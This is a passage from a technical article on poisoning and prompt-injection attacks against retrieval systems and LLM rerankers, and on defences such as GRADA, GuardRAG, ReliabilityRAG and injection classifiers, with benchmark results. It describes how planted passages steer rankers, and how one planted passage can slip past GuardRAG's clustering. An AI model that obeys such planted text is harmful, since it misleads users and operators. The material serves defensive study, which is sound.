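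The main limit of these tests is that a single model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, did both the reranking and the recommending. Text that steers this model in one role is likely to steer it in the other, so a system with two different models might be harder to attack. Yin and colleagues also chose Qwen3-8B partly because earlier tests had shown it to be highly vulnerable. They gave it only product titles and descriptions, while a real shop could also rank by sales and customer ratings, which are harder to fake. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of attack than for predicting results in other systems.

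### How a document can steer its own ranking

If a chunk contains a command, a cross-encoder compares it with the question like any other text. The command is usually off-topic, so it tends to lower the chunk's score a little.

A general language model used as a reranker follows a written request to rank passages, and the same prompt contains the text of those passages. An instruction about the ranking inside a passage is therefore indirect prompt injection. It acts one stage earlier than usual, affecting the choice of passages before the answering model receives anything.

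An instruction in a planted document can replace the ranking task, or it can leave the task alone and change what counts as relevant. In both cases, the reranker still returns a list in the expected format, so a manipulated ranking looks like any other. The manipulation can also push out legitimate documents. If a planted review moves from sixth place to first in a system that passes on five chunks, the chunk that was fifth drops out, and it may have been the one with the right answer.

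With an added instruction aimed at the reranker, even the off-topic kettle review from the earlier example might reach the answering model.

### Model size, architecture and ranking quality

Some rankers are much easier to steer than others. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) compared 0.6-billion-parameter models with larger ones, up to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. It covered pairwise, setwise and listwise ranking, but not pointwise.

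In the first part of the study, each ranker chose the most relevant of two or four passages. The researchers then added an instruction to a passage the ranker had not chosen and ran the comparison again. They counted the attack as a success when the ranker switched to the altered passage. Each combination of model, method and attack had 4,096 trials.

Larger models were generally easier to steer. In setwise ranking, an instruction that replaced the ranking task succeeded 8% of the time against the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, 56% against the one with 4 billion, and about 95% against those with 12 and 27 billion. It also succeeded more than 97% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. A plausible reason is that larger models follow instructions better, whatever the source.

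The Qwen3 family fit this pattern less closely. In one pairwise test, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, more often than against any larger Qwen3 model. Using a small ranker therefore does not guarantee safety. Results for a single model also changed with the attack's wording and its position in the passage, sometimes by 20 points or more, so testing only one version of the attack can make a ranker look much safer than it is.

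The second part of the study measured ranking quality. Each model used setwise ranking to rerank 100 candidates from a keyword search, first with the candidates unaltered and then with an instruction inserted into every candidate that human assessors had judged irrelevant. The next table shows attack success, averaged over the pairwise and setwise tests from the first part, and nDCG@10 in the two right-hand columns.

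| Model | Parameters | Attack success | Quality without attack | Quality under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.8 billion | 3.2% | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 3 billion | 3.3% | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 70.2% | 55.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 56.4% | 62.2 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 45.9% | 67.3 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 88.5% | 71.6 | 24.4 |
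| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 91.9% | 73.7 | 14.9 |

Keyword search alone scored 50.6. Every reranker in the table except the two Flan-T5 models scored lower than that under attack, so the operator would have been better off without a reranker. Models that ranked well also tended to drop the most. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, fell from 72.9 to 14.4. A model that starts with a higher score can fall further, but that only partly explains the drops, since many of the best rankers also ended up with lower scores than Qwen3-0.6B.

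An attacker could hardly reproduce this second test, because they would need to know which candidates are irrelevant and be able to edit all of them. Yin and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. One planted review could not disrupt a list of 100 in this way. The first part of the study, in which a single passage carried the instruction, is closer to what a shop would face, though the reranker had only two or four passages to choose from.

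The two Flan-T5 models are the striking exception. They are encoder–decoder models, in which an encoder processes the whole input and a decoder writes the output. In the encoder, each word can draw on the words before and after it. The other models in the table are decoder-only, so each word can draw only on those before it. Yin and colleagues suggest that this makes decoder-only models give too much weight to instructions late in the prompt. They also suggest that Flan-T5's early training on filling in missing stretches of text may have made it better at detecting words that do not belong.

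The study did not test either explanation, and there is a simpler one. Flan-T5 dates from 2022 and may be worse at following unexpected instructions. Its failure to produce a valid ranking in the listwise format, even without an attack, supports this. However, it is a competent ranker, and Flan-T5-XL scored 69.5 without an attack, which is better than Gemma-3-4B and close to much larger models. The evidence for resilience so far comes from one model family, so tests on newer encoder–decoder models would help to settle whether architecture or age matters more.

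The mixture-of-experts architecture of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters for any one word, gave no such protection. In the first part of the study, the model was about as easy to steer as the ordinary Qwen3-32B, and it lost more ranking quality than any other model tested.

Passage length also seems to matter. Across several test collections, attacks succeeded most often on the one with the shortest documents, which averaged about 50 words. The instruction makes up more of the text in a short passage. Nie and colleagues found that short chunks weakened older poisoning attacks, so shorter chunks may reduce that threat while making planted instructions more effective. The evidence on instructions is weaker, because the collections also differed in subject and in how people had labelled relevance. These findings don't justify choosing a chunk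 size for security.

All these rankers date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be harder to steer, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was with the fixed attack in *AutoDojo*'s tests of agents. But many operators rerank with small open models to save money, so the results for those models remain relevant.

Security is currently one more reason to prefer a small reranker trained to output a relevance score over a general model. An operator who uses a general model should choose a different one from the model that writes the answers, so that an attacker has to steer both.

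A reranker will not remove the hostile passage just by resisting commands, though. One of the rerankers that Tamber and Lin tested was MonoT5, an encoder–decoder model from the same T5 family as Flan-T5. In nearly every test, it still placed most of the altered passages in the top five because the rest of their text was relevant.

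## Comparing retrieved passages with one another to find planted ones

Since a false page can match the question as well as a true one, several newer defences also compare the retrieved passages with one another. A planted passage may resemble the question much more than it resembles the genuine passages. If an attacker plants several, they may make the same claim in nearly the same words, and that claim will usually contradict the genuine passages. These signs depend on how many passages the attacker plants, so a defence that works against five may fail against one.

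### Demoting passages that stand apart

Most published attacks make the planted text match the question but not the other passages the system will retrieve. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, built a reranker that uses this difference. They report that genuine passages had an average similarity of 0.82 to one another, while planted ones averaged only 0.35 to the genuine ones.

GRADA retrieves ten passages when the model is due to receive five. It treats them as points in a network and links each pair with a weight. In the version that worked best, the weight of the link between passages *i* and *j* is

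*w*(*i*, *j*) = max(sim(*i*, *j*) − *α* [sim(*i*, *q*) + sim(*j*, *q*)], 0)

where *q* is the question, sim is a measure of similarity based on shared keywords, and *α* is 0.4. The subtracted term is a penalty for resembling the question.

Suppose similarities run from 0 to 1. Two honest passages with a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.6 each to the question get a link of 0.8 − 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.32. A planted passage has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.5 to one of the honest passages. Its link to that passage would be 0.5 − 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.6) = −0.1, which the formula raises to zero, so there is no link.

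The scores then spread through the network, much as in PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them. All passages start with equal scores. In each round, a passage's new score is 15% of its starting score plus 85% of what its neighbours pass on. Each neighbour divides its score among its links in proportion to their weights. Once the scores settle, the five highest-scoring passages go to the model. A passage with no links receives nothing from the others and ranks near the bottom.

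Zheng and colleagues tested GRADA with one planted document per question. On Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded against GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7% of the time without a defence, 46.5% with a conventional BGE reranker and 3.0% with GRADA. The planted document reached the model for 99% of questions without a defence, 100% with the BGE reranker and 13% with GRADA. These tests kept the planted documents whole, so the BGE reranker's smaller effect supports the suspicion that chunking, more than reranking, caused the large drop that Nie and colleagues reported. GRADA also lowered the success rate of an injected instruction from 98% to 2%, because instructions to a model have little in common with the other passages. GRADA makes no calls to a language model, so it took about 0.05 seconds per question.

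The main drawback is lower accuracy on questions that need several different documents. To tell which of two buildings is taller, for example, a system needs a page about each, and the two pages may have little in common. With no attack, GRADA lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on HotpotQA, a collection of such questions, from 64.3% to 50.0%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 60.0% to 32.0%. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly better with GRADA than without it.

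GRADA relies on planted passages being a minority and having little in common with the rest. When there are many, they can raise one another's scores just as genuine passages do. Zheng and colleagues tested the method with half of the ten retrieved passages planted. It still reduced the attack success rate by 27%, but removed only 38% of the planted passages, whereas dropping five of the ten at random would have removed half of them on average. A planted passage written to resemble the genuine ones would also gain links, and none of the four published attacks in the main tests was designed to do this.

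### Removing groups that agree too closely

Zheng and colleagues planted only one document per question because several planted documents resemble one another, and they argued that a system could merge the repetitions by clustering. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats that resemblance as the sign of an attack and removes groups of passages for being similar, which is nearly the reverse of what GRADA does.

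They checked the assumption on 900 cases, covering three attacks and three question collections. In 862 of them, their clustering put all the retrieved planted passages in one group. This may be partly because the published attacks generate up to five texts for the same question and false answer, so the texts tend to be similar.

GuardRAG has three stages. The first retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-duplicates. If two passages have an embedding similarity of at least 0.98, it keeps only the higher-ranked one.

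GuardRAG's second stage sorts the remaining passages into groups. It measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, lists these distances in order and finds the widest gap between consecutive values. The midpoint of that gap becomes the threshold for this question. Each passage starts as its own group, and the method repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are within the threshold of each other. The threshold has a ceiling of 0.702, which is 80% of the average distance between genuine passages in a separate sample. If the midpoint is above the ceiling, GuardRAG sets the threshold to zero, so no groups merge and no passages are removed.

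The last stage gives each group of three or more passages a suspicion score:

*S* = *r* × log(*n* + 1) × 1/*σ*

Here *r* is the similarity between the question and the centre of the group, *n* is the number of passages in the group, and *σ* is their average distance from the centre, so 1/*σ* measures compactness. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score and passes the rest to the model. High relevance therefore makes a group more likely to be removed, the opposite of its effect in a reranker.

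GuardRAG sets no minimum score for removing a group. If only one group has three or more passages, GuardRAG removes it however low its score is, so the formula matters only when at least two groups are that large.

### Two groups of passages about headphones

Suppose the shop's system retrieves ten passages for the question about opened headphones. Four are planted and give a false deadline of 60 days, three are from genuine policy pages, and the other three are unrelated to one another.

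The distance from each false page to its nearest neighbour is 0.35, and for each policy page it is 0.55. The remaining passages are at least 0.80 from any other passage. The widest gap between these distances runs from 0.55 to 0.80, so the threshold is its midpoint, 0.675. The false pages and the policy pages form two separate groups if the average distance between them is more than 0.675.

| Group | Passages (*n*) | Relevance (*r*) | log(*n* + 1) | Average distance from centre (*σ*) | Score |
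|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False pages | 4 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0.21 | 6.9 |
| Genuine policy pages | 3 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 3.7 |

GuardRAG removes the false pages. Most of the difference comes from compactness, because the false pages are closer together than pages that different people wrote for different purposes.

If the attacker plants only two false pages, two more unrelated passages fill the empty places. The distances and the threshold stay the same, but the false pages now form a group of two, which is below the minimum size. The policy pages are the only group of three, so GuardRAG removes them. The model receives both false pages and no policy page to contradict them.

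One or two planted passages in a cluster of their own can therefore never trigger removal, however suspicious they look. They can be removed only if they fall into the same cluster as honest passages, which are then removed too. Lowering the minimum cluster size to two would expose every pair of similar honest passages to removal, and it still wouldn't help against a single planted passage. This gap is serious because a single planted document can be enough for an attack to succeed even when the system has a reranker, as *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* found.

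### How well GuardRAG works

The main tests used 100 questions from each collection and the embedding retriever Contriever. On HotpotQA, with three planted passages and Llama-2-13B writing the answers, GuardRAG lowered the attack success rate from 76% to 3%. The 76% baseline retrieved five passages, whereas GuardRAG starts with ten. Retrieving ten without any filtering gave 74%, so the extra passages explain very little of the drop.

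Retrieving extra passages matters much more for accuracy than for blocking attacks. With the same five passages as the undefended system, grouping and removal alone cut the attack success rate to 8%, but the model answered only 60% of questions correctly, since removing three of five passages leaves it with little to work from. Starting with ten passages raised accuracy to 86%.

Jiao and colleagues also tested an attack that used feedback from the defence to make the planted passages less alike. GuardRAG lowered the attack's success rate from 77% to 23% and removed 72% of the planted passages, with accuracy at 64%. In another test, which split five planted passages into two groups with different content, the success rate fell from 76% to 6%. GuardRAG can remove only one group per question, yet it removed 99% of the planted passages in this test. The clustering must have merged the two groups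 nearly every time, so the test provides little evidence about attacks whose groups stay separate.

GuardRAG does less well when honest passages agree with one another. Jiao and colleagues measured 90% accuracy on retrieved text with no planted passages. Adding near-identical copies of correct passages made no difference, because the first stage removes copies. Adding honest paraphrases cut accuracy to 72%, and GuardRAG removed about 36% of the honest passages. Paraphrases differ enough to pass the duplicate check but are similar enough to form a tight group.

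Many real collections are full of such repetition. Several newspapers may report the same event from one agency story, and a shop may repeat its returns policy on a dozen product pages. Overlapping chunks could cause the same problem. With OpenAI's default settings, neighbouring chunks share half their text, so three consecutive chunks from one long policy page might form a compact, highly relevant group.

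In one of Jiao and colleagues' examples, the question was which county a Pennsylvania town belongs to. The ten retrieved passages included five planted ones and four honest ones that supported the right answer. The threshold was 0.697, just under the ceiling, and all nine merged into one group. GuardRAG removed the whole group and left only an advertisement for rented flats. The model still gave the right county, presumably from its training data, but it would have no such source for a question about a shop's private policy.

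Before switching GuardRAG on, an operator can run it on a few hundred ordinary questions from a collection known to be clean, to see how often it removes a group and how many useful passages are lost. In the test without planted or repeated text, GuardRAG removed about 11% of the honest passages.

### Keeping the largest set of passages that agree

Similar wording is only indirect evidence of an attack. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether passages contradict one another, and uses each document's rank as evidence of how much to trust it.

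The language model first answers the question from each retrieved passage separately. If a passage doesn't contain an answer, the model replies that it doesn't know, and the system drops the passage. A smaller model, trained to detect contradictions between statements, then compares every pair of answers. The system looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives that set to the language model for the final answer. With up to about 20 passages, the system can check every possible set in milliseconds.

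When consistent sets of passages are the same size, the system uses rank to choose between them. Suppose four passages answer the headphones question. Those ranked 1 and 4 give a deadline of 14 days, and those ranked 2 and 3 give 60 days. The system compares the best-ranked passage in each pair and keeps the pair that contains passage 1. If a false page ranked first, the system would keep the pair with the false deadline.

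Shen and colleagues designed the method for web search, where search engine developers have spent decades making it hard to push a page to the top. A high rank is therefore some evidence of reliability in web search, but not in a private collection ranked only by relevance. For such collections, they suggest using other signals, like the author's seniority or the date of the last update for company documents. The shop could rank its own policy pages above customer reviews.

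Rank only breaks ties in this version, so three matching false reviews would still outvote two policy pages. A second version gives trust more weight and handles longer lists. It draws small samples of passages, choosing trusted ones more often, gets an answer from each sample, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. If planted passages hold 10% of the total weight, a sample of two contains none of them 81% of the time. With 20 samples, the chance that at least half contain none is at least 97.9%.

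### What ReliabilityRAG proves

If the contradiction checker is perfect and fewer than half the passages are planted, the method keeps exactly the honest ones. The honest passages agree with one another, so they form a consistent set containing more than half of all the passages. A consistent set that includes a planted passage cannot include an honest one, so it contains fewer than half.

Real checkers make mistakes, and the proof that allows for these mistakes requires low error rates and at most one fifth of the passages to be planted. Under those conditions, the probability that a planted passage gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. With ten passages, two of them planted, the checker would have to report a false contradiction between two honest answers less than about 6% of the time. The proof also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent,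 although one oddly worded answer could seem to contradict all the others.

A guarantee for large numbers of passages is of little use for a system that uses ten, so Shen and colleagues also ran simulations. They assumed a checker that wrongly labelled 5% of honest pairs as contradictory and missed 20 to 40% of real contradictions. With ten passages, planted ones rarely entered the chosen set until there were about three of them. With 20 passages, this threshold rose to about seven.

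These limits apply to the passages that answer the question, and there may be few of those. On average, only 31% of the Google results that Shen and colleagues collected for Natural Questions contained the right answer word for word. If three of ten results answer a question and the system drops the others, a single planted passage added to those three makes up a quarter of the total, which is over the one-fifth limit but well under a half.

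Genuine passages can also disagree. If the shop shortened its deadline last month and three outdated pages still give the old one, a majority vote will favour the old deadline over the one on the revised page. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for questions with several valid answers and suggest that a system could present each view or ask the user to clarify.

In the researchers' own tests, the method reduced accuracy very little when there was no attack. With GPT-4o-mini and ten passages per question from Natural Questions, accuracy was 66.6% without the defence and 66.0% with it. When the researchers replaced the top passage with one containing an injected instruction, accuracy fell to 31.2% without the defence and 59.6% with it. When they replaced the tenth passage instead, accuracy was 41.0% without the defence and 65.4% with it.

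They also tried an attack aimed at the contradiction checker, using Mistral-7B and the sampling version with 50 passages. When the planted passage ranked first, it entered the chosen set for 72.4% of questions, against 61.4% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the text that got past the checker was also less persuasive. At rank 50, either kind of planted passage entered the chosen set less than 1% of the time. Testing one attack on one small model gives only modest evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks.

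### Three and five planted passages

Jiao and colleagues compared GuardRAG with ReliabilityRAG on the same ten candidates per question, using planted texts from PoisonedRAG. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model and questions | 3 planted: no defence | 3 planted: ReliabilityRAG | 3 planted: GuardRAG | 5 planted: no defence | 5 planted: ReliabilityRAG | 5 planted: GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
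| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 32% | 16% | 6% | 30% | 46% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 22% | 14% | 0% | 40% | 37% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, MS MARCO | 22% | 20% | 12% | 23% | 40% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | 74% | 18% | 3% | 77% | 48% | 6% |
| Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | 68% | 14% | 4% | 80% | 30% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B, MS MARCO | 72% | 12% | 12% | 87% | 42% | 8% |

ReliabilityRAG did reasonably well with three planted passages out of ten and badly with five. Neither result contradicts its proofs. Three is more than one fifth of the passages. With five, even a perfect checker would offer no guarantee, because that guarantee requires fewer than half of the passages to be planted. Once the system drops passages that don't answer the question, the planted ones may well be the majority.

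With five planted passages, GPT-4o was misled more often with ReliabilityRAG than without it on two of the three collections, probably because the method discarded the genuine passages, which were in the minority. Without it, GPT-4o received all ten passages and could compare the two answers. The method's preference for highly ranked documents may also have hurt, because text written to match a question tends to rank high. Both worked examples from Jiao and colleagues list the planted passages in the first five places.

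On MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions, GuardRAG did better against five planted passages than against three. This may be because a group of three falls below the minimum size if the clustering leaves one out. With 100 questions per collection, gaps of a few points could also be due to chance.

The comparison favours GuardRAG, because every test has enough planted passages to form a removable group. With only one or two planted passages, GuardRAG could have removed only legitimate passages, while ReliabilityRAG was designed for that case. GuardRAG's results with newer models are also hard to interpret. With GuardRAG, the attack succeeded against GPT-5 on 0% of HotpotQA questions, but Jiao and colleagues give no figure for GPT-5 without it.

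Speed depends heavily on the set-up. Jiao and colleagues measured 7.7 seconds per question for GuardRAG and 11.3 for ReliabilityRAG on two consumer graphics cards. Shen and colleagues measured a median of 0.61 seconds for ReliabilityRAG with ten passages on one data-centre card. The same system without ReliabilityRAG took 0.17 seconds.

ReliabilityRAG is the better starting point for an operator who knows where each document came from. It can use that information and handle a single planted passage, and it reduces accuracy only slightly. GuardRAG suits open collections where one person can plant many pages, provided that genuine pages rarely repeat one another. Running GuardRAG before GRADA might catch both large groups of planted passages and isolated ones, but neither paper tests the combination, and together they would remove more genuine passages than either does alone.

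### Looking for signs within a single passage

Other defences examine one passage at a time, so they don't depend on how many the attacker has planted. They look for signs that the passage was crafted to be retrieved.

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) propose two methods that work at the retrieval stage in *RAGPart & RAGMask*. Both rely on the idea that when someone adds text to an irrelevant document to make it match a question, the match depends on a small part of the document.

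RAGPart cuts each document into five fragments and computes an embedding for each. It averages the embeddings in every combination of three, which gives ten versions of the document, and runs a separate search with each version. RAGPart keeps the documents that appear most often across the ten result lists. A legitimate document usually keeps its meaning when some fragments are missing, while averaging dilutes the effect of text an attacker has added.

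RAGMask retrieves extra candidate passages and hides one short stretch of each passage at a time. If hiding a stretch sharply lowers the passage's similarity to the question, RAGMask removes that stretch. It then ranks the passages again using the remaining text.

With the Contriever retriever on Natural Questions, four kinds of attack got a planted document retrieved for 78 to 91% of questions. RAGPart lowered this to between 0 and 6%, and RAGMask to between 4 and 9%. These figures measure only retrieval, not whether the planted document would have changed the answer. Both defences also made the system less likely to find useful documents. It found at least one for 78% of questions without a defence, 69% with RAGMask and 54% with RAGPart. The results for RAGMask list different mask lengths for attacked and clean retrieval, so a single setting may not achieve both figures.

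The planted documents in these tests were irrelevant ones with added text. In the shop's collection, an equivalent would be a kettle review altered to appear for questions about headphones. A false returns page is entirely about returns, so no small part of it accounts for the match. Pathmanathan and colleagues say that their methods may fail on such documents, and they argue that the retrieval stage cannot detect them.

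*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) looks for instability instead. The method scores each passage several times while randomly hiding some of its words or switching off some of the retriever's internal units. Each time, it computes a gradient, which describes how the similarity score would respond to tiny changes in a small set of the retriever's parameters. If the gradients vary a lot between runs, the method penalises the passage. The penalty is strongest for passages with high similarity scores, since only those are likely to reach the model.

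ProGRank reduced the rate at which planted passages reached the top 50 to around 30% on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and the effect was stronger on HotpotQA. It relies on planted passages matching the query through a few fragile features, which is plausible for text that an attacker has tuned against a retriever. There is no obvious reason for the match to be unstable when the planted text is fluent, false and answers the question, and Yin, Qi and Cheng do not assume that it is unstable for all planted passages. An operator who cannot inspect the retriever's parameters can run ProGRank on a substitute model.

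The detector proposed by Moradi and colleagues applies a similar idea to the reranker, using the cross-encoder's internal activations. Two passages with the same relevance score can produce different activations, so the activations contain information that the score alone does not. An operator has to run the cross-encoder directly to use the detector, which does not work with a hosted reranking service that returns only scores.

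## Screening passages for embedded instructions

An injection detector checks a passage for text addressed to the model, regardless of how well the passage answers the question. In the headphones example, it is meant to catch the instruction to recommend a rival shop, which the reranker let through in an otherwise relevant review. It cannot catch a planted page that only states a wrong deadline, because that page contains no instruction.

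Detectors that match passages against a list of suspicious phrases need the least compute. Small classifiers trained on examples need a little more, and language models prompted to judge each passage usually need the most.

### Phrase lists

A phrase list is a set of keywords and text patterns. The software flags any chunk that matches one of them and can show a reviewer which one matched. This method needs no training and takes almost no time to run.

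Shire and Kim (2026) wrote a list of suspicious text patterns as a baseline for *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors. The patterns covered attempts to cancel earlier instructions, requests to reveal the developer's hidden instructions, role-play and signs of encoded text. On ordinary test data, everything the list flagged was an attack, but it flagged only 3.5% of the attacks. It also flagged 22.9% of a set of harmless texts about security and AI, because people who write about attacks use the same words as attackers. Shire and Kim fixed the list in advance, so one tuned to a particular collection might do better.

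*CAITLYN* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents can write their own defences, compared its pattern-based guard with a trained detector. The guard raised no false alarms in the tests that measured them, while the detector flagged between 0% and 57.7% of harmless cases. However, attacks succeeded more often against the guard than against the detector in nearly every comparison.

### Small trained classifiers

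Developers train a small neural network as a classifier on thousands of texts labelled as attacks or harmless. The classifier takes one piece of text, often at most 512 tokens, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It usually has no access to the user's question, so it can't check whether an instruction fits what the user wanted.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, named after their 86 million and 22 million core parameters. According to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's original, the classifier labels text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version had a separate label for text that might make a model follow an instruction unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. The narrower definition may exclude some instructions embedded in retrieved passages, such as a review that politely asks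 the assistant to mention another shop without openly overriding anything.

According to the same card, the larger model takes 92.4 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on a data-centre GPU, and the smaller one takes 19.3. Groq, which hosts open models, charged $0.03 per million tokens for the smaller model in 2026, so screening five 800-token chunks for each of 1,000 questions would cost about 12 cents.

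ProtectAI v2, an older classifier from 2024, labels text as either harmless or an injection. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* limits it to English and advises against running it on system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) because it produces false positives on them. Legitimate instructions can be hard to distinguish from injected ones by their text alone.

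*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced a classifier now called PIGuard. It uses the same base network as ProtectAI v2 and was trained on about 77,000 texts, mostly from 20 public datasets. A fifth of the texts were attacks. PIGuard took about 15 milliseconds to classify each text.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can also screen passages for embedded instructions if the prompt describes what to look for. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gave a model the user's request and one piece of outside text, and asked whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. Liu calculated the score from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", as in pointwise ranking.

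A language model used as a judge can take the user's question into account, and an operator can change its definition of an attack by editing the prompt. However, judges are slower than classifiers. In Li and Liu's tests, GPT-4o took 7.9 seconds per text, about 500 times as long as PIGuard, and its average accuracy was only slightly higher, at 85.5% against 83.5%. Newer and smaller models are faster, but a judge with 7 or 8 billion parameters still needs far more computation per chunk than a classifier with a few hundred million. An attacker may also be able to steer the judge through the hostile text it processes, as with rerankers that are language models.

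Giving a small classifier the question did not bring the same benefit. Liu tried this with Sheltron, a 2026 classifier that has a separate input field for the user's goal. Its false alarm rate on one set of harmless texts rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. The developers do not document this use, so they may never have trained the classifier for it.

Language models can also clean a passage instead of flagging it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a model that removes instructions from tool outputs, the text that software tools return to an agent. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, travel bookings, bank accounts and chat. With GPT-4o as both agent and cleaner, attacks succeeded 0.02% of the time and the agent completed 69% of its tasks under attack. With Llama 3.3 70B as the cleaner, the figures were 0.68% and 62%. Cleaning would keep the genuine part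 of the headphones review, which dropping the chunk would lose. But the cleaner has to write out the text again, which takes longer than giving a one-word verdict and could introduce errors into a policy page. The attacks were also fixed, so the near-zero success rates may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the cleaner.

### How a commercial service screens documents

Microsoft sells a detector called Prompt Shields as part of its Foundry platform. One part checks what users type, and another looks for "document attacks", which are instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other third-party content. Operators can run the second part on user input, tool responses or both. Microsoft's definition is broader than Meta's because it includes commands to falsify, hide or push specific information, so the instruction in the headphones review would count.

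For each request, the service returns two true-or-false values that show whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the text. The documented response contains no score, so an operator cannot adjust the threshold. The operator can choose between blocking and "annotate" mode, which only records the detection. For false positives, Microsoft suggests switching to annotate mode, checking which types of attack cause them, and exempting trusted sources. The shop could exempt its own policy pages, if only staff can edit them, and screen only customer reviews.

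Spotlighting, a feature that is off by default, encodes documents in base-64 so that the model treats them as less trustworthy. The encoded text uses more tokens, which can push large documents over the input limit. The model also sometimes mentions the encoding in its answer.

Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation from 2024 listed a limit of 10,000 characters of documents per call, with an error for anything longer, and warned that the service might work less well in languages other than English. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway (software that passes requests between an application and its model) that splits longer text and checks the parts one after another. Ten 800-token chunks are roughly 30,000 characters, so they need at least three calls. By default, the gateway blocks the request if the detector fails or takes too long. This keeps unscreened text away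 from the model, but a detector outage also stops the assistant.

Commercial detectors are harder to compare than open ones. Liu tested none, because they are closed. In 2024, Li and Liu tested one, Lakera Guard, which caught 53% of attacks and took 0.7 seconds per text.

### Detection rates on three benchmarks

Liu tested fifteen open detectors and two language-model judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on texts from three benchmarks. For AgentDojo, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task without a language model and recorded the outputs, which were all harmless because the data contained no attacks yet. Liu then placed published attacks in the simulated data, ran the same calls again, and counted any output that differed from the clean run as injected. This gave 585 harmless and 432 injected outputs.

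τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu added published attacks to its product names, which an outside seller could plausibly write, and compared 584 injected outputs with 1,533 harmless ones. The third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and answers to programming questions, with instructions inserted at the beginning, middle or end.

Tool outputs, like retrieved chunks, are outside text that a system gives to a model. However, the tool outputs in these tests are records in data formats such as YAML and JSON, while most retrieved chunks are ordinary prose. BIPIA's emails are closer in form to a typical document collection.

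The table gives the share of injected texts that each detector flagged when its threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless texts in the same benchmark.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor-1.5B (2026) | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
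| Prompt Guard 2, 22M (2025) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A detector's result on one benchmark poorly predicts its result on another. Liu measured how well the detectors' rankings agreed across benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The agreement was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench and 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA. PIGuard leads on BIPIA largely because its training data included BIPIA texts. Of the other detectors, Sheltron did best on BIPIA at 57%, and most caught less than a fifth.

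Detectors will therefore probably do worse on prose than the AgentDojo column suggests. The judges did fairly well on tool outputs, though not as well as the best classifiers, and did badly on BIPIA. Liu used only one prompt for them, which asked about actions the user had not requested, and a broader question might have caught more. Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds because all the attacks were static.

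### False alarms on harmless text

Liu also ran the detectors on harmless text alone, at their default threshold of 0.5. The text included the tool outputs and 7,504 chunks of 80 to 220 words from software documentation, business emails and educational web pages. A task counted as blocked if the detector flagged at least one of its harmless tool outputs.

| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
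|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
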